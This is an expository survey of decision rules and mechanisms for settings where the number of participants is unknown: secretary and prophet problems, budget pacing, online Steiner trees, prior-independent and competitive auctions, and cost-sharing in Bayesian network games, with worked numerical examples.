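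Zhang and Jaillet prove that, for every known distribution, some rule with a single switching point has at least 1/e of the best possible chance of success. Let λ_i be the probability that the i-th applicant turns up and is the best of all. Hiring a record at position i succeeds with probability i·λ_i, so no rule can do better than the largest of these values, θ, which occurs at some position K. Since λ_i never rises with i, each of the first K applicants is the best of all with probability at least θ/K. With exactly K applicants, that probability would be 1/K. The standard rule for K applicants therefore keeps at least a fraction θ of its usual success rate. That usual rate is at least 1/e, so the rule succeeds with probability at least θ/e. In the example, K is 100, and the rule for 100 applicants succeeds with probability 24.7 percent.

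The theorem compares one rule with the best rule for the same distribution. Under the distribution of Abdel-Hamid and colleagues, even the best rule usually fails, so knowing the distribution does not guarantee a good chance of success.

Zhang and Jaillet show that an employer who doesn't know the distribution of N can learn it from relatively few past hiring rounds. If N rises from i to i′, the success rate of any rule changes by at most 1 − i/i′, so the employer can treat values of N within a few percent of each other as equal. Getting within ε of the best success rate takes about 1/ε² past rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and this number barely depends on how large N can be. In simulations with eight kinds of distribution, the success rate of a rule learned from one past round was on average 7.6 percentage points below the best possible, and that of a rule learned from ten rounds was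 1.2 points below.

Planning for an average is much worse when N varies widely. When N was equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000 and there were 500 past rounds to learn from, planning for the mean lost 12.1 percentage points, planning for the median lost 6.9, and the learned rule lost less than 0.1.

### Using a clock instead of a number

In 1984, F. Thomas Bruss found a rule that requires knowing neither the number of applicants nor its distribution. *On the 1/e-strategy for the best-choice problem under no information* (Bruss, 2020) reviews his model, in which applicants arrive at independent random times and the employer knows the distribution of these times. The employer can then measure time from 0 to 1 by the expected share of applicants who have arrived. The rule is to reject everyone until time 1/e, then hire the first applicant who is better than everyone before. If applicants arrive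 at an even rate over ten days, the employer rejects everyone for about the first 3.7 days.

To see why this works, suppose the employer waits until time x, and the best applicant comes at a later time t. If nobody came before t, the employer hires the best applicant. Otherwise, the best of the earlier applicants is equally likely to have come at any moment before t. With probability x/t, that applicant came before x, so nobody between x and t sets a record and the employer hires the best applicant. For every N of at least one, the chance of success is therefore at least the integral of x/t over t from x to 1, which is x·ln(1/x), or 1/e when x = 1/e.

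The actual chance of success is 63 percent with one applicant, 43 percent with two and 37.2 percent with five, and it falls towards 36.8 percent as N grows. The distribution that limited the employer to 1/H_n does not impose that limit here, because the employer can use the clock to estimate what share of the applicants has already come.

The employer now has to know when people tend to arrive. Bruss considers this easier to estimate than how many will come, which seems right for something like a website with a steady daily pattern of visits. But if a change in the deadline causes everyone to arrive in the first three of the ten days, an employer following the rule hires nobody.

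No other rule does better than Bruss's 1/e rule for every N. But Bruss and Rogers (2020) showed in *Answer to an open question concerning the 1/e-strategy for best choice* that it isn't optimal for an employer with no information about N, at least under one formal definition of "no information". The question had been open since 1983. In their model, the expected number of further arrivals is proportional to the rate of arrivals so far. If only one applicant has arrived by just before time 1/e, hiring that applicant succeeds with probability 58 percent, compared with 29 percent for continuing with the 1/e rule.

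### Selling an item before it disappears

A gambler who opens boxes of prizes one by one faces a similar problem, but wants a high expected value rather than the single best prize. Prophet inequalities compare the gambler with a prophet who sees all the values in advance. *Predict and Match* (Alijani, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020)ाstudies a seller, in the gambler's role, with one item that disappears after a random number of buyers, H, with mean μ. The seller knows the distribution of H, while the prophet also knows exactly when the item will disappear. Each buyer's value for the item is drawn independently from the same distribution, and the score is the value of the buyer who gets it.

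The seller sets one price, chosen so that a fraction 1/μ of buyers would pay it. On average μ buyers come, so the prophet can't do better than selling for certain to a buyer from the top 1/μ of the distribution. The seller's buyers are equally good on average, but the seller makes a sale only if one of them comes before the item disappears. The seller therefore gets at least a share

1 − E[(1 − 1/μ)^H]

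of the prophet's expected value. If exactly ten buyers always come, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. If the item instead has a 10 percent chance of disappearing after each buyer, the mean is still ten but the share falls to 52.6 percent.

Alijani and colleagues prove that this second case, the geometric distribution, is the worst among distributions with a monotone hazard rate, meaning that the item's chance of disappearing at the next step never decreases the longer it has lasted. For all of these distributions, the prophet's expected value is at most 2 − 1/μ times the seller's, and no other pricing rule can improve this factor for geometric horizons. With such a horizon, a buyer who will pay the price is as likely to appear at each step as the item is to disappear, so the seller sells the item only slightly more than half the time.

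When there are several items that disappear independently, a seller who changes prices over time can still stay within a constant factor of the prophet, but the proven factor is about 53. A fixed price isn't enough, because its ratio grows without limit as the number of items rises. If the items all lasted for the same known time, a fixed price would get almost as much as the prophet when there are many items.

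The condition that all buyers come from the same distribution also matters. Suppose 20 buyers come in a known order, the h-th values the item at 2^h, and the item disappears with probability one half after each buyer. A seller who waits for the h-th buyer still has the item with probability 2^−(h−1), so the expected value is 2 for every h. The prophet sells to the last buyer before the item disappears, for an expected value of 21. The seller knows every value, the order and the distribution of the horizon, so the gap comes only from not knowing when the item will disappear.

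Even with identically distributed buyers, the seller can do very badly if the horizon has an irregular distribution. Alijani and colleagues construct a distribution in which each possible horizon is much longer than the previous one and half as likely. Suppose, for example, that each is about a thousand times as long as the last, and that the best value typically doubles with every thousandfold increase in buyers. A seller who waits for a value twice as high is then only half as likely to get it, so every target gives an expected value of roughly 1. The prophet picks the right target each time, so each possible horizon adds roughly one half to the prophet's expected value, for a total of about 10 if there are 20 horizons. The prophet's advantage can grow at least as fast as log n / log log n, where n is the longest possible horizon, even if the seller knows every buyer's value in advance.

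### Wider classes of horizons

Giambartolomei, Mallmann-Trenn and Saona (2024), in *IID Prophet Inequality with Random Horizon*, found that the same single price works for many more horizons. The seller's share depends on H only through E[(1 − 1/μ)^H], so the price works whenever this quantity is no larger than it would be for a geometric horizon with the same mean. They make the stronger assumption that E[t^H] is no larger for every t between 0 and 1, which defines the G class in reliability theory. The factor 2 − 1/μ holds for every horizon in this class.

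Giambartolomei and colleagues give the example of an item that lasts for one, two, three or four buyers with probabilities 50, 25, 5 and 20 percent. The chance that it disappears after the current buyer falls from one half to one fifth at the third buyer and rises to one at the fourth. The hazard rate therefore isn't monotone, but the distribution belongs to the G class and has a factor of 1.49. They also prove this factor for horizons that don't vary too much. For long horizons, a standard deviation of up to about 77 percent of the mean is small enough.

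If the inequality goes the other way for every t, no single price guarantees any constant share. This class includes horizons whose hazard rate falls over time, but the proof doesn't show whether the same is true for those horizons alone. Giambartolomei and colleagues also found a family of horizons on which no single-price rule guarantees a constant share but the secretary rule does. Under this rule, the seller refuses every buyer in roughly the first 1/e of the longest possible horizon, then sells to the first buyer whose value is higher than all earlier ones. This result is surprising because the rule ignores the distribution of values and uses only the ranking of the buyers so far.

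### Spreading a budget over an unknown number of requests

An advertiser with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each page view without knowing how many there will be. *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty* (Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar, 2023) studies such problems when the requests (here, page views) are independent draws from one unknown distribution. If the advertiser knows the number of requests T and has a budget B, it can aim to spend B/T on each request. The fraction of the hindsight optimum it achieves then approaches 1 as T and B grow together. Balseiro and colleagues instead assume the advertiser knows only that T lies between τ1 and τ2.

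An advertiser that plans for a guessed number of requests can spend its budget badly if the guess is wrong. Suppose it has $10,000 and plans for 10,000 requests, though the actual number could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000. It spends $1 on each request until the money runs out. It leaves $9,000 unspent if only 1,000 requests come, and runs out of money after the first 10,000 if 100,000 come.

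The loss from a wrong guess depends on how the reward varies with spending. Suppose spending x on a request earns x^r, where r is between 0 and 1. When r is close to 1, reward is nearly proportional to spending, so an advertiser that leaves 90 percent of its budget unspent loses nearly 90 percent of the reward. When r is close to 0, even a tiny amount earns nearly the full reward for a request, so an advertiser that misses 90 percent of the requests also loses nearly 90 percent of the reward. The guess of 10,000 therefore guarantees at most 10 percent of the hindsight optimum, and any other guess is worse. In general, planning for one horizon guarantees at most √(τ1/τ2) of that optimum.

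Online learning usually handles an unknown horizon by planning for a short one, then for one twice as long, and so on. That approach fails here because the first plan would use up the whole budget.

Balseiro and colleagues instead let the target spending fall over time. Let s = 1/(1 + ln(τ2/τ1)). The advertiser aims to spend s·B/τ1 on each of the first τ1 requests, and s·B/t on the t-th request after that. The targets for the first τ1 requests add up to s·B, and the later targets add up to about s·B·ln(τ2/τ1), for a total of about B. If the horizon is T, the ideal target would have been B/T per request. Every target up to that point is at least s times this amount, and Balseiro and colleagues prove that the schedule therefore earns at least a share s of the optimal reward, apart from an error that shrinks as the numbers grow.

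In the example, τ2/τ1 is 100 and s is 1/5.605, or 0.178. The advertiser aims to spend $1.78 on each of the first 1,000 requests, 18 cents on the 10,000th and 1.8 cents on the 100,000th. These targets add up to $1,784 for the first 1,000 requests, $4,108 for the next 9,000 and $4,108 for the last 90,000. To stay close to them, the algorithm puts a price on each dollar of budget, which it raises when it has spent too much and lowers when it has spent too little. It spends on each request only as much as is worthwhile at that price.

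| Plan, when between 1,000 and 100,000 requests may come | Guaranteed share of the hindsight optimum |
|---|---|
| Spread the budget over 1,000 requests | at most 0.01 |
| Spread the budget over 10,000 requests | at most 0.10 |
| Spread the budget over 100,000 requests | at most 0.01 |
| Falling schedule | at least 0.178 |
| Any plan | at most about 0.66 |

Falling schedules can guarantee more than the formula for s gives. When τ2/τ1 = 10, the formula gives 0.30, but the best schedule, which a computer can find quickly, guarantees 0.54.

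### Why no plan can get everything

The last row of the table comes from a second argument. Take r = 1/2, so that spending x earns √x. The hindsight optimum for T requests is then √(B·T). To have a share c of it whenever the requests stop, the advertiser must earn c·√(B·τ1) from the first τ1 requests, and the cheapest way to do this costs c²·B. After that, each new request raises the optimum by about √B/(2√t), and earning a share c of this rise costs c²·B/(4t). The total must fit within the budget, so

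c² · (1 + ln(τ2/τ1)/4) ≤ 1.

For τ2/τ1 = 100, c can't exceed 0.68. Setting r to about two thirds lowers this limit to 0.66. For very wide ranges, Balseiro and colleagues prove an upper limit of e·ln ln(τ2/τ1)/ln(τ2/τ1). The guaranteed share therefore falls roughly as 1/ln(τ2/τ1), although they left open whether the true rate includes the ln ln factor.

Every request in this argument is identical and the advertiser knows its value in advance, so the entire loss comes from not knowing how many requests will arrive. A better model of individual requests therefore can't raise the limit, and a stochastic model of each arrival gives little protection when an adversary still chooses the number. The limit also holds for some distributions of T that the advertiser knows, so uncertainty about the number can cause a loss even without an adversary.

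### Adding a forecast of the horizon

A correct forecast of the number of requests helps more. In Balseiro and colleagues' plan, the advertiser spends a fraction α of the budget according to the falling schedule and spreads the rest evenly over the predicted number of requests. The advertiser gets at least a share 1 − α + α·s of the optimum if the forecast is right (the plan's consistency), and at least α·s however wrong it is (the plan's robustness). Both guarantees are subject to the same small error as before.

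With τ2/τ1 = 100 and the budget divided equally, consistency is 0.59 and robustness is 0.09. Trusting the forecast fully raises consistency to 1 but lowers robustness to 0 in this formula. Balseiro and colleagues also show how to compute the schedule with the highest consistency for any required level of robustness. This schedule always does at least as well as the simple split.

They tested this on an employer with 500 places and between 400 and 1,600 applicants, whose values were uniformly random. An employer who trusts a forecast of 400 applicants has no reason to be selective. When 1,200 came instead, the plan based entirely on the forecast did far worse on average over 100 runs than a plan with a required robustness of 0.6.

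### Building a network as customers arrive

Mistakes are easier to correct when buying network links than when spending a budget, because a planner who has bought too few links can buy more. In the online Steiner tree problem, an adversary can force a logarithmic competitive ratio on any planner who cannot change existing routes. But if the customers are k independent draws from a known distribution, the method of Garg and colleagues keeps the expected cost within 4 times the expected optimum. It buys a tree for a sample of customers in advance.

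The sample must contain k − 1 customers, so the planner needs to know how many will come. *Online Network Design with Outliers* (Anagnostopoulos, 2010) makes the same assumption in a version where the planner may leave some customers unconnected.

The proof of the factor 4 can be extended to a planner who prepares for j customers when k actually come. Suppose first that k is larger than j. The sample tree costs at most 2·E[OPT], where OPT is the optimum for k customers. When a newcomer is the i-th draw, counting both sampled and real customers, their expected connection cost is at most 2/i times the expected optimum for i customers. Adding up these costs gives a total of at most about

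2 · (1 + ln(k/j) + j/k) · E[OPT].

This is 4 when j equals k, and 11.2 when 100 times as many customers come as planned. Preparing for too many customers can raise the total much more. If all the customers are far apart and the planner prepares for 100 times as many as come, the total is about 101 times the optimum, because nearly all the links in the sample tree go to customers who never come.

A planner who knows only a range should therefore prepare for the smallest number in it, which keeps the ratio within about 2·(2 + ln(τ2/τ1)). If that number is 1, the planner has no sample tree and runs the greedy algorithm. The bound is then logarithmic in k, which greedy guarantees even when an adversary chooses the customers' locations.

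## Auctions in which the seller does not know who will bid

In a sealed-bid auction, the seller can count the bids before setting any price, whereas a seller who quotes a price to each buyer on arrival has to guess how many more will come. The auction's seller must still fix the rules in advance, without knowing how many people will bid or what they will be willing to pay. The seller nearly always loses revenue by not knowing what bidders will pay, but often loses none by not knowing how many there will be.

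### One reserve price for every turnout

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid affects whether they win but not what they pay, so bidding their true value is best whatever the others do. Economists call such an auction truthful. The seller can add a reserve price and keep the item if every bid is lower. If only one bid reaches the reserve, that bidder wins and pays the reserve.

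In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out which auction earns the most when the seller knows the distribution of values. Suppose each bidder's value comes independently from the same distribution, F(v) is the probability that a value is at most v, and f is the density. A bidder with value v has the virtual value

v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

Fu, Immorlica and colleagues (2018), in *Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction*, state the theorem as follows. The seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner. If the distribution is regular, meaning that a bidder's virtual value never falls as their value v rises, the seller should sell to the highest bidder whenever that bidder's virtual value is at least zero. This is a second-price auction whose reserve price is the value at which the virtual value reaches zero.

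The formula for the best reserve price does not include the number of bidders. Suppose n bidders have values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the seller raises the reserve r by a tiny amount ε. The seller gains ε if exactly one bidder is above the reserve, which has probability n·r^(n−1)·(1 − r). The seller loses a sale at price r if the highest value lies between r and r + ε, which has probability n·r^(n−1)·ε. The factor n·r^(n−1) cancels when we set the expected gain equal to the expected loss, leaving 1 − r = r, so the best reserve is 1/2 for every n.

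| Bidders | Revenue without a reserve | Revenue with a reserve of 1/2 | Best fixed price | Revenue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

A seller who posts a fixed price needs to know how many buyers will come, because the best price rises with their number. In the auction, competition raises the price when many people come, and the reserve price matters only when few do. The same auction rule is optimal for any number of bidders, so it earns as much as the seller could by knowing that number in advance. Its competitive ratio is therefore 1, whether an adversary or a random draw decides how many bidders come.

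This requires that the number of bidders be independent of their values. If bidders in crowded auctions also tend to have higher values, the best reserve may change with the number of bids.

### Doing without the distribution

A seller who doesn't know the distribution can't calculate the best reserve. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer showed in 1996 that, for regular distributions, a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the best possible auction with n bidders. One extra bidder is therefore worth at least as much to the seller as knowing the distribution. In the table, two bidders without a reserve bring in 1/3, while one bidder with the best reserve brings in 1/4.

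This also gives a guarantee to a seller who can't recruit more bidders. An auction with n bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the best auction with n − 1 bidders. Removing one of the n bidders at random keeps the one with the highest virtual value with probability (n − 1)/n, so the best auction with n − 1 bidders earns at least that share of what the best auction with n earns. The auction without a reserve therefore earns at least (n − 1)/n of the optimum for every regular distribution. Theorists call such an auction prior-independent because its rules don't depend on the distribution, though it is still judged by its average revenue over that distribution.

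The guarantee is 90 percent with ten bidders, 50 percent with two, and zero with one. With two bidders, the worst distributions have a few people who would pay a great deal. Suppose a bidder's value is at least x with probability 1/(1 + x), up to a maximum of 99, so one bidder in a hundred would pay 99. The best reserve price is 99, which brings in 1.97 on average, compared with 0.99 without a reserve.

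No fixed reserve can improve the guarantee, because any positive reserve earns nothing if all the values are below it. Fu and colleagues improve it by randomising. For two bidders, their seller runs an ordinary second-price auction with probability 85 percent, and otherwise offers the item to the higher bidder at twice the lower bid. This raises the guarantee from 50 to 51.2 percent. In the example, doubling alone brings in 1.19, so the mixture earns 1.02, or 51.8 percent of the optimum. But with uniform values, the same mixture lowers revenue from 0.333 to 0.308. That is a large loss for such a small gain in the worst case, unless the seller has reason to expect a few very rich bidders.

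Guruganesh, Mehta and colleagues (2022) report in *Prior-Independent Auctions for Heterogeneous Bidders* that later work raised the two-bidder guarantee a little further, to 51.9 percent. They also report that if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, a stricter condition than regularity, the plain second-price auction guarantees 71.5 percent with two bidders, and no prior-independent auction can do better.

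### Bidders who rarely turn up

In the guarantee of (n − 1)/n, n is the number of bidders who actually come, which may be much smaller than the number of potential bidders. Suppose 100 people are each interested with probability 1 percent, independently, and anyone interested would pay 1. Without a reserve, the seller earns 1 only if at least two interested people come, which has probability 26 percent. With a reserve of 1, the seller needs only one, and the probability is 63 percent. The auction without a reserve therefore earns about 42 percent of the optimum. The theorem can't be applied with n = 100, which would give 99 percent, because a distribution in which most people have a value of zero is not regular.

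*Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (Tang and Wang, 2026) studies a seller who knows only the distribution of the second-highest value, for example from the final prices of earlier auctions without a reserve. The seller does not know the individual bidders' value distributions or, in part of the analysis, the number of bidders.

In one example, the item sold for 1 in half of the earlier auctions and for nothing in the rest. Some of the sales at zero must have involved a single bidder who would have paid 1. If there are two potential bidders who are equally likely to come, each must come with probability 0.71 to produce these prices, so at least one comes with probability 0.91. If there are very many potential bidders who each come rarely, the number who come follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1.68, and at least one comes with probability 0.813. This is the worst case,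 so a reserve price of 1 earns at least 0.813 on average for any number of potential bidders, compared with 0.5 without a reserve.

In general, let G(p) be the probability that the second-highest value is below p. A reserve of p earns at least

p · (1 − z) + E[amount by which the second-highest value exceeds p], where z · (1 − ln z) = G(p).

The expectation counts as zero when the second-highest value is below p. Tang and Wang prove this bound for any number of bidders, even if their distributions differ. The gain can be small. For example, if past prices were uniform between 0 and 1, the best reserve by this formula is about 0.52, which raises guaranteed revenue from 0.5 to 0.532.

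However, the bidders must be independent. If two bidders in the first example always either both came or both stayed away, past prices would look the same, but a reserve of 1 would earn only 0.5, because there would never be a lone bidder who would have paid nothing without it.

The best rule also depends on which values the seller has observed. If the seller knows only the distribution of the highest value, Tang and Wang show that a fixed price gives the best guarantee, because there may be only one serious bidder. This holds when the number of bidders is unknown, even if their values are correlated. If the seller instead knows the distribution of the lowest value, the guarantee improves with the number of bidders, so the seller can safely plan for the smallest number that might come.

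### Selling copies without assuming any distribution

In *Competitive Auctions*, Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues assume no distribution. The seller has unlimited copies of a good, such as an audio file, and each bidder wants one. An auction is truthful exactly when the price each bidder faces doesn't depend on their own bid, though it may depend on everyone else's.

Goldberg and colleagues compare an auction's revenue with the most that a seller who saw every bid in advance could earn from a single price that sells at least two copies. If the bids are z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ … ≥ zₙ, this benchmark is the largest value of k·z_k for k from 2 to n. They require two sales because no truthful auction can guarantee a constant fraction of the benchmark without that requirement. If one bidder values a copy at 1 and another at x, the price offered to the second can't depend on x, so an adversary can make x far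 larger than any price the auction is likely to offer.

An obvious auction offers each bidder the single price that would earn the most from the other bidders. If bidders' values are drawn independently from the same bounded distribution, its revenue approaches the optimum as the number of bidders grows. But suppose 10 people bid 10 and 90 people bid 1. A single price of either 10 or 1 would earn 100. For each person who bids 10, a price of 10 would earn 90 from the others and a price of 1 would earn 99, so the auction offers a price of 1. For each person who bids 1, a price of 10 would earn 100 from the others and a price of 1 would earn 99, so the auction offers a price of 10 and makes no sale. Only the ten high bidders buy, and they pay 1 each, so the total revenue is 10 instead of 100.

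Goldberg and colleagues prove that every deterministic auction that ignores the order of the bids has this kind of weakness. They solve this by tossing a coin for each bid to divide the bidders into two groups. The seller works out the best single price for each group and offers it to the other group. No bidder can influence their own price, so the auction is truthful.

In a variant that is easier to analyse, the seller finds the best single-price revenue in each group, and then tries to raise the amount R found in one group from the members of the other. The seller looks for the largest k such that k members would each pay R/k, and charges each of them that price. The attempt succeeds in the group with the higher possible revenue, so the auction earns at least the smaller of the two revenues. Suppose the benchmark sells to two bidders at price p, for a revenue of 2p. With probability one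 half, the coin tosses put them in different groups, and the auction earns at least p. On average it therefore earns at least a quarter of the benchmark. The guaranteed share is also a quarter for three buyers and rises towards one half as the number of buyers grows, so the competitive ratio is 4.

The simpler auction, which swaps the best prices between groups, probably has a ratio of 4 too. Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan (2013), in *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods*, proved a ratio of 4.68 in general and 4 if at least six bids reach the benchmark price. If all bids lie within a fixed range, the auction's revenue approaches that of the best single price as the number of bidders grows.

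No truthful auction can guarantee a ratio below 2.42 for every number of bidders. Goldberg and colleagues prove this with random bids that each exceed x with probability 1/x, for every x ≥ 1. Any price of at least 1 earns 1 on average from each bidder, so with two bidders no auction can earn more than 2 on average. Both bids exceed x with probability 1/x², so the lower bid averages 2 and the benchmark, which is twice the lower bid, averages 4. The ratio is therefore at least 2 for two bidders. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 13/6 for three bidders, and the bound approaches 2.42 as the number of bidders grows.

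Chen, Gravin and Lu (2014), in *Optimal Competitive Auctions*, proved that these limits can be reached for every number of bidders. Their theorem shows that suitable auctions exist but doesn't explicitly describe them. Among auctions from earlier work, the best ratio they list that holds for any number of bidders is 3.12.

### Whether to trust a prior

Goldberg and colleagues argue for worst-case analysis because sellers often can't find out the distribution in advance, or find it impractical to recalculate a reserve for every auction. They concede that an adversary is not a realistic model of bidders, but argue that an auction that does well against one will also do well in gentler conditions. Parkes (2007), in *Online Mechanisms*, argues that the choice of approach depends on the market. A search engine that sells adverts has enough data to build an accurate model of its buyers, while the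 seller of a completely new product does not. Guruganesh and colleagues point out that even a seller with plenty of data has a problem, because distributions change and bidders who know that the seller is learning from their bids have a reason to manipulate them.

The choice between competitive analysis and a stochastic model can change the conclusion. *Auctions with Online Supply*, by Babaioff, Blumrosen and Roth, considers a seller who knows how many bidders there are but not how many items will arrive. Its main result is a separation between truthful mechanisms that face an adversarial supply and those that face a supply drawn from a known distribution.

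A worst-case ratio also depends heavily on the benchmark. In the proof of the 2.42 limit, even a seller who knows the distribution can't earn more than 1 per bidder. The whole gap comes from comparing the seller with someone who sees the actual bids, so market research could not reduce it. Chen and colleagues also tried a weaker benchmark, the most a seller could earn by choosing with hindsight how many copies to sell and charging the highest losing bid. The best possible ratio then falls from 2.42 to e − 1, or about 1.72. They note that there are no formal criteria for preferring one benchmark to another.

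Prior-independent design avoids this difficulty by using the best auction for the true distribution as its benchmark. The ratio of an auction's revenue to this benchmark then measures how much the seller loses by not knowing the distribution, and the seller still doesn't have to estimate anything. The test is fair only when the bidders resemble each other, because no truthful auction can guarantee a fixed share of what a single very rich bidder would pay.

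Guruganesh and colleagues propose an auction for bidders whose values come from different regular distributions. The seller picks a number τ, and the auction sells only if the highest bid exceeds the next by a randomly chosen factor. It earns either at least a share of order 1/ln τ of the optimal revenue or at least τ times the revenue of a second-price auction. They also prove that this guarantee is close to the best possible. With two bidders and τ = 100, for example, the share of the optimum in such a guarantee can be at most about 54 percent for any auction.

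Regularity matters as well. *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2022) allows any distribution of values between 0 and 1 and measures regret, the gap between the highest value and the seller's revenue. A second-price auction with a random reserve minimizes the worst-case regret, which is 0.368 with one bidder, 0.324 with two and 0.290 with ten. It never falls below 0.281, however many bidders there are, because the adversary can choose a different distribution for each number of bidders, including ones in which serious bidders are rare. If the bidders' values can be correlated in any way, the regret stays at 0.368, since the adversary can arrange for only one bidder to matter.

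### Bidders who choose when to arrive

All these auctions collect the bids before setting prices. If the seller has to answer each bidder on arrival, the price can depend only on earlier bids. *Competitive analysis of incentive compatible on-line auctions* (Lavi and Nisan, 2004) characterised the truthful auctions of this kind and gave one for a large number of identical items that has the best possible competitive ratio for both revenue and total value to the buyers. For goods in unlimited supply, having to answer immediately raises the best ratio against the weaker benchmark of Chen and colleagues from 1.72 to somewhere between 2 and 2.42, according to *Competitive analysis via benchmark decomposition* (2014).

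Bidders who can wait can also manipulate the auction by delaying their bids. Parkes gives the example of an ice cream seller who can make one cone an hour and holds a second-price auction for each. Two buyers, who value a cone at 100 and 80, are there for both hours. A third, who values it at 60, is there only for the second hour. If everyone bids honestly on arrival, the first buyer wins the first cone and pays 80. But if that buyer waits an hour to bid, the second buyer gets the first cone for nothing, and the first buyer then wins the next one for 60. Each auction is truthful on its own, but buyers can choose which auction to enter and therefore whom to compete with.

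The seller can remove this incentive by charging each winner the lowest bid that would have won them a cone at any time during their stay. Both winners then pay 60, and neither gains by waiting. This auction always achieves at least half of the highest possible total value. Whenever it misses a buyer whom the ideal schedule would have served, it has sold that hour's cone to somebody who values it at least as much, so each sale has to make up for at most one missed buyer. No deterministic truthful auction can guarantee more than half, while an algorithm that could rely on honest reports can guarantee 62 percent.

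The result assumes that buyers can't report arriving earlier or leaving later than they really do. The assumption about departures is reasonable for a tour group with a fixed departure time, for example. Without it, no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee any constant share of the total value.

Timing also matters when there is only one item. A seller could use the secretary rule and charge the winner the highest earlier bid. Parkes describes a case with six bidders in which the seller watches the first two without selling, and they bid 6 and 2. The next two bidders have values of 4 and 8, so the item goes to the bidder with value 8 at a price of 6. But if the bidder with value 6 waits until after the bidder with value 4 has arrived, the seller watches the bids of 2 and 4 instead. The bidder with value 6 then wins at a price of 4.

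Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Parkes (2004), in *Adaptive Limited-Supply Online Auctions*, solve this by giving early bidders a chance to win. If the highest bidder so far is still present when the watching phase ends, that bidder gets the item at the second-highest price so far, which is 2 in the example. Otherwise, the seller offers the item to later bidders at the highest price from the watching phase. Hiding an early arrival therefore no longer benefits a bidder who can wait.

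Their auction earns, in expectation, at least a quarter of what an ordinary second-price auction would earn if everyone were present at once, which is the second-highest value. A watching phase that covers half the bidders gives this guarantee. If the early leader is still present when the phase ends, the seller earns the second-highest value whenever the top two bidders both came in the first half. If the early leader has left, the seller earns it whenever the second-highest bidder came in the first half and the highest in the second. Since values are matched to arrival times at random, each arrangement has a probability of about one quarter, so the guarantee is the same whether or not bidders tend to wait.

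The guarantee for total value is 1/e. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also prove that, in a slightly more general model, no truthful auction can guarantee more than two thirds of the second-price revenue or half of the highest value.

The seller still has to know how many bidders will come, unless the watching phase ends at a fixed time, as in Bruss's rule. Bidders would not gain by waiting until after that time, because they would face a price at least as high as the one they would have paid by bidding early.

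## Games in which the participants do not know who else is present

In the network results so far, the customers who participate know who else is present. Real customers seldom have this information. When they have to guess, some of the earlier guarantees fail, including the logarithmic guarantee for rankings that held for every possible set of customers.

### Sharing a link with people who may not be there

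Christodoulou, Leonardi and Sgouritsa (2017), in *Designing Cost-Sharing Methods for Bayesian Games*, study the multicast game with customers whose locations are drawn independently from one distribution. The operator and the customers know the distribution, but each customer learns only their own location. The number of customers is fixed, but a customer at the root needs no links, so the model also covers customers who do not take part. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every customer minimises their expected bill, given how the others choose their paths.

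Under any budget-balanced billing rule, the expected cost of such an equilibrium can be at least ½√n times the expected optimum, where n is the number of locations. The proof uses a simple network. Suppose there are 10,000 locations, each with a direct link to the root that costs 1 and a link to a central hub that costs 0.01. A link from the hub to the root costs 1. There are 10,000 potential customers, and each location has at least one customer 1 percent of the time. About 100 locations are therefore active, and connecting them through the hub costs about 2.

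Now suppose that every customer uses their direct link and pays at most 1. A customer who moved alone to the hub would pay 1.01. They could also go through the hub to another customer's location and share that person's direct link. The two short links would cost 0.02, but 99 percent of the time the other location is empty and the customer would pay for the whole direct link. Either way, the expected bill is at least 1.01, so nobody moves. The expected total cost is 100, about 50 times the optimum.

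If the customers knew who was present, a ranking would prevent this. The top-ranked customer would take a direct link, and everyone else would join it through the hub for 0.01 or 0.02. With 100 active customers, the greedy bound limits the cost of any ranking to about 8.4 times the optimum on any network.

If customers don't know who else is present, a ranking has only the bad equilibrium here. The top-ranked customer would pay 1.01 through the hub, so they take the cheaper direct link. The second can't expect anyone higher-ranked at the hub, so they do the same, and so on down the ranking. Equal splitting also has a good equilibrium, in which everyone uses the hub and pays about 0.02, but this doesn't improve its price of anarchy, which depends only on the worst equilibrium.

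### Balancing the budget only in equilibrium

Christodoulou, Leonardi and Sgouritsa avoid the lower bound by relaxing budget balance. They argue that if customers will end up in an equilibrium, there is little reason to require payments to match costs outside equilibrium. They call this weaker condition "budget balance in the equilibrium".

This allows the operator to enforce any plan that assigns a fixed path to each location. Customers whose planned paths include a link split its cost equally, and anybody else who uses the link pays a penalty larger than the cost of the whole network. Following the plan is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is each customer's best choice whatever the others do. In equilibrium nobody pays a penalty, and payments equal costs for every set of customers who might turn up.

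The price of anarchy is therefore no higher than the plan's approximation factor. For the multicast game, the operator can use the master tree that a planner builds from a random sample of customers. This tree gives a constant factor on every network. In the hub example, the sampled tree almost certainly passes through the hub, and the expected cost falls from 100 to about 2.

Without budget balance off the equilibrium, the operator comes close to giving customers orders. Separability was meant to stop the operator from fining every departure from the cheapest tree, but the operator can now attach those fines to individual links. Customers have little strategic choice left, and the remaining loss comes from planning. A customer who chooses the wrong link by mistake would also face an absurdly large bill.

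Posted prices are a milder version. The operator gives each link e on the master tree one price for everybody, equal to its cost divided by the expected number of users, given that there is at least one. With k customers who each need the link with probability a, the price is

c_e · [1 − (1 − a)^k] / (k·a).

The customers no longer need to predict anything, since their bills don't depend on who else is there. In the hub example, each pays about 0.01 for their short link and 0.01 for the link from the hub. (Links outside the tree still carry a prohibitive price.)

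Payments now match costs only on average. If 80 customers use the hub, the operator recovers about 80 percent of the cost of its link to the root, and if 120 do, about 120 percent. No anonymous price can avoid this. For example, if each of 100 customers needs one of two separate links, with probability one half each, the chance that a link's users pay exactly its cost is at most 8 percent, whatever its price.

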